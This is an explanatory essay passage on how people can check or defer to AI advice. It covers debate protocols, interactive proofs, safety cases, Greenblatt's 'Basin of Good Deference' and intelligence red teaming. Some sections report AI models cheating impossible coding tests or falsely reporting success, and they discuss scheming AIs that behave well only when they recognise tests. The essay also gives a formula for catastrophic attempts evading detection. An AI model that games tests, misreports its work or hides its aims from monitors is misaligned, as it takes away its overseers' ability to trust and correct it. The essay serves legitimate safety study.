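If the quotation had said $4.00, the opponent would have lost, but the manager would have learned less, because the plan could still be bad if the opponent had attacked the wrong figure or both AIs had overlooked the cost of retraining nurses. An opponent that noticed the missing cost could raise it. The debate rules in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) let a debater contest both the parts of an argument and whether they support the conclusion.

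### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues use an analogy to explain how complicated a question can be before this method stops working. The analogy comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation.

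Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program. Working alone, the program can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI presents a solution and the program checks it, the pair can answer the questions in NP, which include puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If the program judges a debate with a polynomial number of turns, optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

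In symbols, Alice can win a debate about question *q* exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where *H* is the judge and the *x*'s are the statements. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer such that, whatever Bob replies to that, and so on, the judge finds in her favour. She doesn't have to present every possible exchange, because Bob will choose the replies that are worst for her.

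One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 180 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are below 512. If she truthfully says 97, she is claiming 83 in the upper half, where there are only 75, and Bob points to that half. They keep splitting the disputed range, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

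In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a judge must read when two AIs debate. One AI writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the first AI's result for that step and the step's two inputs. For a calculation with *m* steps, this takes log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. They also proved that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

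Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. They show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but a real AI may be unable to find it. Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to reach that limit.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges, and kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning. For example, they introduced cross-examination when debaters exploited ambiguous wording. In the version for AIs, the opponent can ask a copy of a debater, saved earlier in the debate, what it meant. The copy doesn't know what has been said since.

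They had no such remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and spot checks rarely help the judge tell the two apart. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

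Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater arguing that RSA-2048 has no factors can pick a number *X* and claim that it has no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. The security of a widely used encryption system depends on that being too hard.

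Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool many judges, because judges could see that searching for factors is much harder than checking a short proof. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct hard-to-spot arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. The debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the sub-claim and repeats the process. A debater with a wrong answer soon has several false premises, without knowing which they are. An honest adviser could end up in the same position by accident, for instance with a cost projection that depends on hundreds of plausible assumptions.

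The judge also cannot reject every long argument, because good advice may need one. Barnes and Christiano say that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. They conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough that the debaters could find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not matter. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a short proof that a fast, randomised checker can verify.

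### Writing out the argument, or putting odds on it

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the AI write out its whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. The opponent goes through all of it and points to a mistake, and the judge examines only that step. The method is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

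In one example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, saying there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If an opposing AI objects, human raters look at that study. The first AI wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the opponent wins.

This method assumes that a complete, checkable argument exists, so it does not cover much of the expert judgement that worried Barnes and Christiano. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and small differences in those judgements must not add up to a different conclusion. People take part only during training. After training, the two AIs still debate each new question, but the user trusts the first AI's answer unless the second finds a flaw.

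*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still splits a claim into sub-claims but changes the opponent's task. The first AI, the prover, splits its claim, and the second, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover gains only if it gets the direction right, and it gains more the larger the estimator's error. The process repeats on the chosen sub-claim, and human judgement settles the last round.

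Suppose a plan will work only if ten sub-claims are all true, and both AIs believe that exactly one is false but can't tell which. Under the older rules, an opponent picking a sub-claim to challenge at random would choose a true one nine times out of ten and lose. The estimator can instead give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the plan a 0% chance of working, which is consistent if exactly one sub-claim is false. The prover must then show that one of the 90% estimates is wrong. It will probably pick a true sub-claim, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so it gains little. If the prover defends that sub-claim with the same kind of argument, the error in the next round is at most about one point.

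This protection makes some true claims harder to defend, because an estimator could give the same probabilities to a sound plan that needs all ten sub-claims. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, which means that small errors about the sub-claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each sub-answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number and a smaller ρ means a more stable claim. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. A claim that needs ten sub-claims to be true has ρ = 10.

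The prover must also be able to answer every sub-claim in its own argument correctly. If either condition fails, the method may reject good advice, but the estimator can still counter bad arguments. It can do this with effort comparable to the prover's as long as each split has only a few parts, because the proven bound on its work grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim. This protection also holds only on average over many questions, so it suits a developer training an AI better than a manager approving one plan. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026. Under the corrected theorem, obfuscation is much less useful to a dishonest AI, but there is no way to confirm a true claim supported only by fragile arguments.

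### Questioning a single AI

Two papers from 2026 do without the opposing AI. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, one of them truthful. They use interactive proofs, a method from cryptography in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The standard methods work for precisely defined calculations but fail when the answer also depends on an outside source, such as human judgement or the web. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no method of this kind can work for every computation that depends on outside sources. If an error in any one outside answer would change the result, the verifier has to check them all.

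Chen and colleagues show that questioning can work if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. To change the result, an AI must then falsify more than that fraction, so spot checks will probably catch it. If it has to falsify 5% of the answers, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. The AI must also commit to its answers in advance, so that it can't change them to suit the verifier's questions. Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require robustness when people supply the answers, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. They also give a method that needs only a single query for outside sources with a particular algebraic structure.

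Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use a fallible person as the verifier. In one of their examples, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, each check has a 2% chance of exposing the conflict, whatever the AI says. The organiser accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. Asking the AI for clarification may suggest what to check next, but Zhang and colleagues don't count its replies as evidence.

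More checking isn't always better when the checker makes mistakes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and any mistake counts as a failure, a schedule with no conflicts has about a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. The claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts can meet those conditions, but a prediction that a reorganisation will improve morale probably can't.

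### The parts of the circle that remain

Debate prevents a single adviser from controlling which arguments and evidence the user sees. The opponent decides what to contest and can bring in evidence that the adviser left out, such as a safety recall. But this applies only to what the two AIs debate. If they debate which pump to buy and the adviser then drafts the contract alone, no opponent has challenged the contract's terms, such as a five-year maintenance agreement.

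The opponent may share the adviser's errors. Irving and colleagues propose training debaters by self-play, in which an AI competes against copies of itself. If both copies learned the same outdated safety limit, neither will contest it, however large the reward.

The judge may also reach the wrong verdict after a good debate. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. They suggest using several judges, training them, or relying on debate only for subjects that people judge well. Even a narrow dispute can end in something the judge doesn't understand. In a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, for example, the disputed step might involve concepts the judge has never met. The judge also has to use the opponent's objections properly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako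 and Goyal, 2026), which reports experiments with AI judges, links the benefit of a critic to whether the judge checks the critic's objections instead of taking them on trust.

A user can imitate debate by opening a second chat and asking for the strongest case against the recommendation. This may produce an objection that the user can check, such as the price of the tubing. But as Kenton and colleagues point out, the theoretical guarantees are for AIs that have trained on debate until honesty is their best strategy. A chatbot that has only been told to disagree is not rewarded for finding the real flaw, and may offer one that only sounds serious.

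## The view that a tested AI may be trusted beyond what can be checked

A debate between AIs still ends with a person checking something, such as a price in a supplier's quotation. Sometimes there is nothing like that to check, or checking would take too long. A hard-to-check question is one whose answer the judge cannot verify in time with reasonable effort and expense. For example, a hospital has to decide whether to merge two wards before it can find out whether the merger will improve care.

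Deference means acting on an AI's judgement without being able to check it. Some AI researchers think deference can be justified if the AI has done well enough on questions with known answers.

People already treat instruments this way. A nurse can test a thermometer in melting ice and in a water bath of known temperature, and then trust its reading of 39°C in a patient. The driver with the fuel gauge had no such test, because she only compared the gauge with itself. Even on the strict view, a test against known answers is an independent check, but it covers only the questions in the test. The dispute is about how far the result extends to other questions.

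### Why checking everything stops being practical

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safety Cases* how a developer could justify releasing a powerful AI system. The developer could argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it reliably behaves as intended. Once systems become too complex for people to assess, the developer may have to rely on "deference to credible AI advisors", accepting other AIs' judgement that the system is safe. For example, an adviser might have to judge whether thousands of pages of technical research show that a new system is safe.

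Clymer and colleagues set two conditions. The advisers must be able to make judgements at least as reliable as those of the people who would otherwise decide. They must also be trustworthy, meaning that they consistently make judgements of that quality when they can. Clymer and colleagues expect capability to be fairly easy to confirm by watching the advisers work. Trustworthiness is harder to confirm, because an adviser might do its best only where people can check it.

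The standard for judging the adviser is human performance. If a hospital committee makes bad purchases 10% of the time and an adviser would make equally serious errors 5% of the time, a hospital that rejects the adviser for being fallible will buy more bad equipment.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers the much larger step of letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. He argues that developers who don't defer will find it increasingly hard to compete, and that sufficiently capable AIs will be impossible to contain anyway. Checking is slow because some work is about as hard to verify as to do. A project that would take people several years might take them years, or at least many months, to review.

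Greenblatt also describes partial deference, in which people rely on AIs for some tasks and keep checking or doing the others themselves. This is closer to what a hospital manager might do with a chatbot.

He argues that people should defer to AIs when their best guess is that deferring beats the alternatives. If they had very little time left, that could be true even of AIs that were probably working against them, so people who decide to defer to an AI do not always believe it is reliable.

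### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People hand over trust when they rely on an AI not to act against them, even though it could seriously harm them if it did. They hand over decisions when the AI chooses what to do, or when a person formally approves its choices but in practice accepts whatever it recommends.

Trusting an AI and letting it make decisions can each happen without the other. If an AI writes the software for a hospital's pumps and nobody reads the code, the hospital is trusting the AI, even though its managers still decide which pumps to use and when. If an AI reorders tubing within a monthly limit and staff can cancel any order, it makes decisions but can do little harm. An AI might also deserve trust and still be a poor choice to put in charge, because it could be honest and obedient but willing to take risks that the hospital would not.

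Suppose a president makes every decision but relies on briefings that an AI has written. The president formally keeps control, but the AI selects the facts, lists the options and estimates their consequences. If it leaves out the best response to a crisis, the president probably won't choose it. Asking the AI whether the briefing is complete only produces a self-endorsement. The officers who planned to intercept the Chinese ship also made their own decision, but they based it on a report that a chatbot had got wrong. Greenblatt doubts that deference would be much less demanding if people made the final strategic decisions with AIs advising them.

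In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith discusses AIs that do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Before then, AIs could work without waiting for approval while people evaluated the results and stepped in when they saw a problem, though this depends on people being able to see the problem.

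The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about moral questions and revise their values. The AIs would first have to meet several conditions, including strong evidence that they have no hidden aims and a record of good decisions in low-stakes roles, such as running a company. For a period after that, people would make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. But the president's briefings suggest that by the time leaders routinely consult an AI on such decisions, they may already have handed over more of them than they realise.

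### The Basin of Good Deference

Greenblatt thinks the first AIs that people defer to only need to be good enough to make the next ones better. He says AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the AIs they build are more so, without causing a catastrophe along the way. The term compares them to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back towards the middle after a small push but not after one that sends it over the rim.

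A made-up example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose an AI has 10 serious flaws in its judgement. When it builds its successor, it finds and fixes half of them but introduces 2 new ones, so the successor has 7. If the pattern continues, the AI after that has 5 or 6. Now suppose a worse AI, also trying to improve its successor, has 30 flaws. Because its judgement is poor, it fixes only 3 and introduces 5, so its successor has 32.

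Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not about how it works or how easy it is to enter. He suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts in capability and judgement, and guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. This guess assumes the good start, which the tests would have to establish. Making further deference go well is also a task whose results people can't effectively check.

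He mostly assumes that people have dealt separately with scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims and behaves well until it has a chance to pursue them. He also sets aside tampering by outsiders and AIs that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. These are large assumptions. By his own estimate, if a developer tried hard to reduce the risks and had months to do it, scheming would account for most of the remaining risk.

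Greenblatt warns that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks", and he would much rather people secured more time for safety work. He expects testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have to do it in a few months.

Some of his safeguards are circular. Part of the AIs' job would be to keep reassessing how well deference was going and to bring people back in if that seemed better. The AIs might also make the case for deferring to them in the first place, though he says people would have to discount it in case the AIs were malign. He also wants a separate process for noticing when things go wrong.

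### Tests with answers from elsewhere

The simplest test uses past cases. The hospital could give an adviser the files from 50 old equipment purchases, as they stood on the day of the decision, and compare its recommendations with how the equipment performed. The adviser must not already know what happened, because a chatbot that had read about a pump's recall could avoid the pump without any skill at assessing pumps. For research, Greenblatt suggests removing known results from an AI's training data and testing whether it can reproduce them. He also suggests using work that organisations never published.

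Testers can also plant errors to measure how reliable the adviser's endorsements of its own advice are. The hospital's engineers could collect 100 of its recommendations that they have confirmed to be sound, put a serious mistake into 50 of them, and ask the adviser in new conversations whether each one is sound. If it endorsed 48 of the 50 unaltered recommendations and 10 of the 50 altered ones, a yes would multiply the odds that a recommendation was sound by 4.8, slightly more than a pass on the outside test described earlier would. But this figure applies only to mistakes like the planted ones, and the adviser may be worse at spotting its own.

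Planted errors can help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 40 of the 50 errors planted in a long report, along with 8 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the report had about 10 real errors, and about two remain. If the real errors are harder to find, more of them remain.

The same method can test the people doing the evaluation. Clymer and colleagues propose that an auditor train AIs to behave in known ways and then check whether the evaluators can predict what those AIs will do.

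When an AI adviser is tested on forecasts, nobody knows the answers yet, so it cannot have read them. Testers can also check whether the adviser is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the events to which it gives a 90% chance happen. Greenblatt likes forecasting as a test because it may require many of the same strategic abilities as hard-to-check work, though the test is less informative if developers have trained the AI specifically to forecast. Testers must also wait for the outcomes, so a forecast of savings over five years takes five years to test.

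Staged implementation tests advice by acting on a little of it at a time. The hospital could put ten of the recommended pumps on one ward before buying 200. Its engineers should decide in advance what would stop the purchase, such as a single alarm failure or a flow error above 5%. The adviser can suggest stopping conditions, but the engineers should make the final choice. If nobody has set a limit, people can easily explain away a disappointing result, and a fluent adviser can supply the explanation.

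Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers widen an AI's use gradually, so that its work is never drastically different from what they have tested. Greenblatt suggests a long trial run, perhaps a fifth as long as the period of deference that would follow. If the AIs worked 50 times as fast as people, such a trial could cover a project that would take many people several years.

Clymer and colleagues also give a formula for how much a strict stopping rule can achieve. Suppose a developer withdraws all its AIs as soon as it catches one attempting something catastrophic. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and the developer catches it with probability *c*, then

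chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one = s ÷ (s + c)

If an AI has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being caught on each attempt, and it keeps trying until one or the other happens, its overall chance of success is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, so an AI that learned from its unnoticed failures would have a better chance.

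### What 300 trials without a failure can establish

Suppose an adviser answers 300 questions with known answers and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

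The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. An adviser that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what people knew about the adviser beforehand.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
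|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% failure rate may be fine for choosing office furniture. But if the adviser answers 10,000 questions, it could make about 100 mistakes, and the test doesn't show how bad the worst would be. Clymer and colleagues compare such rare failures to a brake cable that never snaps in testing but snaps in one of the many cars sold. They use 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of an AI's use, which is much stricter than a 0.1% chance of failure on each question.

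The trials must also resemble the questions people will ask later. If the 300 trials are 30 rewordings each of ten purchases, and the adviser answers every version of a purchase in the same way, they count as only ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. The result also applies only to the version of the AI that was tested, so it may not hold for a chatbot that has since been updated.

Finally, the graders have to recognise failures. If they miss half of all failures at random, 300 apparent successes put the bound at about 2%. If they always miss a certain kind of failure, the trials put no limit on how often that kind happens.

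### From checkable questions to hard-to-check ones

Testers can't grade an AI on a representative sample of hard-to-check questions, because they would need to know the correct answers. They have to use questions they can check and hope that the results carry over to the rest. An adviser that reads pump specifications without error might still be poor at judging whether to merge two wards.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect AIs to perform worse where people can't check their work. The paper, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about AIs that research how to make other AIs safe. Some of that research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when they judge it. If developers train an AI on human approval of such work, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers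 are least likely to catch, even if the AI isn't scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues point to signs of the problem in models from the first half of 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These cases were easy to catch because people knew the tasks were impossible. The researchers expect such errors to become harder to catch as people give AIs work that is harder to verify.

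They also argue that an overall conclusion can be wrong even when each piece of research behind it is sound within its limits. Suppose five studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is about 1 in 3,000. If all five rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be close to 20%. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences later work would expose the mistake, but here a developer might release a dangerous system first.

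An AI that recognises tests creates a separate problem. Clymer and colleagues describe AIs that behave well until they think misbehaving would succeed. Even 300 perfect trials would show only how such an AI behaves when it thinks it is being tested, and more trials would not help if it could recognise them all. The clue can be as small as a file name. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which the AI under test could read.

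Greenblatt would try to measure how well good behaviour carries over to tasks that are harder to check. Developers could train an AI using graders who have ten minutes per answer, then have experts spend a week checking each answer in a sample. If the experts find many faults that the graders missed, the AI has probably learned to satisfy the graders. By varying the graders' time and the difficulty of the tasks, developers could see how quickly quality falls as checking gets harder, and use that trend to estimate quality on tasks nobody can check. Greenblatt doesn't expect the results to be that tidy. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues beyond what anyone can measure, and scheming could break that trend.

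Another approach is to move towards harder questions in small steps. Clymer and colleagues describe people using AIs they already trust to help develop and check slightly more capable ones, so that no step takes an AI far beyond what someone has tested. This works if each generation corrects more errors than it adds, which again raises the question of whether the AIs are in the basin.

Carlsmith would start with the research that people can check. He is fairly optimistic about automating work that experiments or formal proofs can test, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. AIs could then do a great deal of that work, including research on how to evaluate the more conceptual questions, whose answers people can often check only by thinking about them.

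He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a physics textbook is accurate, a reader can study the book or look into who wrote it and how. People often have good evidence that a human colleague made an honest effort. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so people have to rely more on examining the work.

In a 2026 study, Anthropic tested AI agents on checkable research by looking at whether they could train common failures out of AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It chose these failures partly because many have public benchmarks, which let the researchers measure success. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even this kind of work is full of judgement calls, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. An AI can pass a benchmark for deception and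 still deceive people in ways the benchmark's designers didn't think of. Carlsmith's plan is more promising if checkable research involves fewer of these judgements.

Another reply is that delegation has never required full verification. Scientists rely on results they have no time or money to reproduce, and employers rely on staff to handle cases the rules don't cover. On this view, an AI also needs some discretion, and people can reasonably trust it if it handles unusual cases in a stable, predictable way and lets them correct its mistakes. But a scientist who publishes false results can lose their career, and colleagues may eventually find the error. An AI doesn't face the same consequences, and people can correct a mistake only if they notice it. When an AI reorders tubing for a hospital, a wrong order turns up within days and staff can send it back. But if it recommends merging two wards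 and care gets worse, the hospital may not be able to tell whether the merger was the cause.

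## The view that the challenge must come from a separate human team

Intelligence analysts often have to judge questions that are hard to check, such as whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, and they may learn the answer too late to act on it. Several intelligence services have concluded that the people who reached a judgement should not be the only ones to test it. They appoint a red team to challenge a plan or assessment, or a devil's advocate, which can be a person or a unit, to argue against the prevailing judgement.

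On this view, the chatbot that recommended a pump is not well placed to find flaws in the recommendation, and neither is the manager who spent an afternoon discussing pumps with it. Other people should do that, and they need their own access to the evidence and a way to reach whoever makes the decision.

### Why analysts are badly placed to test their own judgement

In 1973, Israeli intelligence believed that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win, a belief later known as "the concept". Brookings' *The fog of certainty* describes how analysts had enough information to warn of the attack by Egypt and Syria on 6 October, but held on to this belief until the last minute.

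US analysts made much the same mistake. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reprints a joint assessment from two days before the attack, which called major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". On the day of the attack, the CIA argued in a bulletin that military action made little sense for Egypt. Richard Shryock, who led the US review of the failure, thought analysts were prone to three hazards: they had preconceptions, their colleagues' agreement reinforced those preconceptions, and the daily flow of reports absorbed their attention.

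Shryock thought a challenger could be useful without knowing more than the analysts, because the challenger would have a different perspective, free of at least some of their preconceptions. An outsider may make more mistakes than an expert and still be a useful check if the mistakes are different.

Many of his colleagues disliked the idea of an official devil's advocate. Some thought analysts and their managers should question judgements at every stage of the work, which would make a separate challenger unnecessary. Others expected anyone playing the role to take increasingly extreme positions. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for the main national assessments, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. One of those officers asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissenting view that nobody had grounds to accept.

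That last objection is partly right. A devil's advocate argues against a judgement whether it is good or bad, so the advocate's disagreement is no more informative than an endorsement from a chatbot that endorses everything. The advocate is useful for finding specific problems, such as an overlooked document or an assumption that nobody can defend.

### From the 1973 war to the law of 2004

After the war, an Israeli commission of inquiry found that the country's leaders had seen only the assessment of AMAN, the military intelligence agency. The Jerusalem Post recounts that the commission wanted the foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to do more analysis of their own. The commission's report also led AMAN to set up a review department, which became known as "Ipcha Mistabra", Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary, the opposite seems true".

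*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how the unit worked. Kuperwasser had run AMAN's research division, whose papers the unit criticised. Experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers arguing against the official assessments, and examined disasters that nobody in the defence establishment expected. Their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the managers under criticism could not block them. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

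In the United States, the director of central intelligence, William Colby, wrote to Henry Kissinger soon after the 1973 war that analysis needed "an automatic challenge". After working on the details for more than a year, his staff proposed in February 1975 that a senior officer be appointed as devil's advocate, normally only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. A 1976 exercise that set a team of outsiders, Team B, against the CIA's analysts of Soviet power left many in the profession wary of the approach.

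The CIA created a permanent unit only after another intelligence failure, the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days after the attacks, George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally about the full range of issues that analysts covered. Its memos were meant to provoke thought, not to be authoritative.

Congress went further in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for alternative analysis, which means deliberately testing other explanations and conclusions. The Belfer Center (2024) traces the intelligence community's written analytic standards to the same law. Those standards are in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, and one of them requires analysts to consider alternatives.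 In 2005 the presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) asked for groups "licensed to be troublesome", but warned that they shouldn't simply take a harder line than everyone else.

Britain's defence ministry has a similar arrangement. Its Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives independent advice directly to the defence secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), an article on the civil service's blog.

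### Two meanings of "red team"

The name "red team" comes from war games, in which red traditionally stands for the enemy. A red team originally played the enemy to predict the enemy's actions, but the term now also refers to a team that looks for faults in its own side's plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses "red cell" for a group that plays the adversary and "red team" for one that challenges its own organisation.

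US usage is less consistent. The CIA's Red Cell does more than play adversaries, and the 2004 act treats "red team analysis" as another name for alternative analysis. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of techniques for analysts, uses the term to mean playing the adversary. AI developers generally use "red teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave, which is closer to playing the adversary than to reviewing a plan.

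The *Red Team Handbook* (2012), from the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, explains how to play an adversary. The organisers choose people who know the adversary's language, culture and working conditions, and separate them from the regular analysts. The team asks questions in the first person, such as whose opinion the foreign leader would seek, and drafts memos or orders the leader might write. These papers leave out the usual caveats because they are meant to make readers reconsider how the adversary thinks. In 1973, a team playing the Egyptian president might have asked what he could gain from a war he expected to lose.

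A hospital could use the same technique on a contract that a chatbot drafted. Someone could play the pump supplier and look for ways to profit from the wording, which might draw attention to the five-year maintenance agreement. But most AI advice needs a red team in the newer sense.

### Checking assumptions and comparing hypotheses

The CIA starts with a key assumptions check, which has four steps:

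1. Write down the current judgement.
2. List everything that must be true for it to hold, including what nobody has stated.
3. Ask of each assumption why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
4. Keep only the assumptions that the judgement needs, and note what information would undermine them.

The UK Ministry of Defence suggests looking for phrases such as "typically" and "experience has shown", which often hide an assumption. Reviewers also ask whether each assumption was once true but may no longer be, and how the plan would have to change if it were false. They then label it supported, caveated or unsupported. The Israeli "concept" would have been a good candidate for this review, as would a chatbot's statement that nurses typically need little training on a new pump.

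The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from picking a favourite among several possible explanations and collecting evidence for it. Analysts write down all the plausible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true together. They then list the important evidence, assumptions and missing evidence, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, they ask which items most affected the result and whether it would change if one of them were wrong.

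The CIA's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Analysts could have compared the hypotheses that it was an eccentric cult, a terrorist group, a political movement or a criminal gang.

The matrix below applies the same method to the 1973 war. A tick means the information is consistent with the hypothesis, and a cross means it is not. The ratings are illustrative and benefit from hindsight.

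| Information before the attack | Exercise and defensive precautions | Limited attack to regain some territory | All-out war to defeat Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian units are moving to the front | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Egypt has been holding an exercise since late September | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| A Syrian officer says the moves are defensive | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Egypt and Syria would probably lose an all-out war | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
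| Soviet families are flying home from Egypt and Syria | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Number of crosses | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The troop movements and the exercise fit every hypothesis, so they don't help analysts choose between the hypotheses. The exercise and limited-attack hypotheses tie with one cross each, so analysts have to examine what those crosses depend on. The cross against a limited attack rests on the assumption that the Syrian officer knew his government's plans and was telling the truth. Without that assumption, nothing in the matrix counts against a limited attack. The departure of the Soviet families is harder to reconcile with an exercise, though an analyst could have attributed it to a quarrel between Moscow and its allies.

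The list of hypotheses matters even more than the ratings, because someone who knows the evidence can spot a wrong tick, but nothing in a finished matrix shows that a column is missing. Without the column for a limited attack, the exercise hypothesis would have won, with one cross to two. "The concept" gave reason to doubt that Egypt would launch an all-out war, but it did not rule out a limited attack made for political gain.

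### Devil's advocates and rival teams

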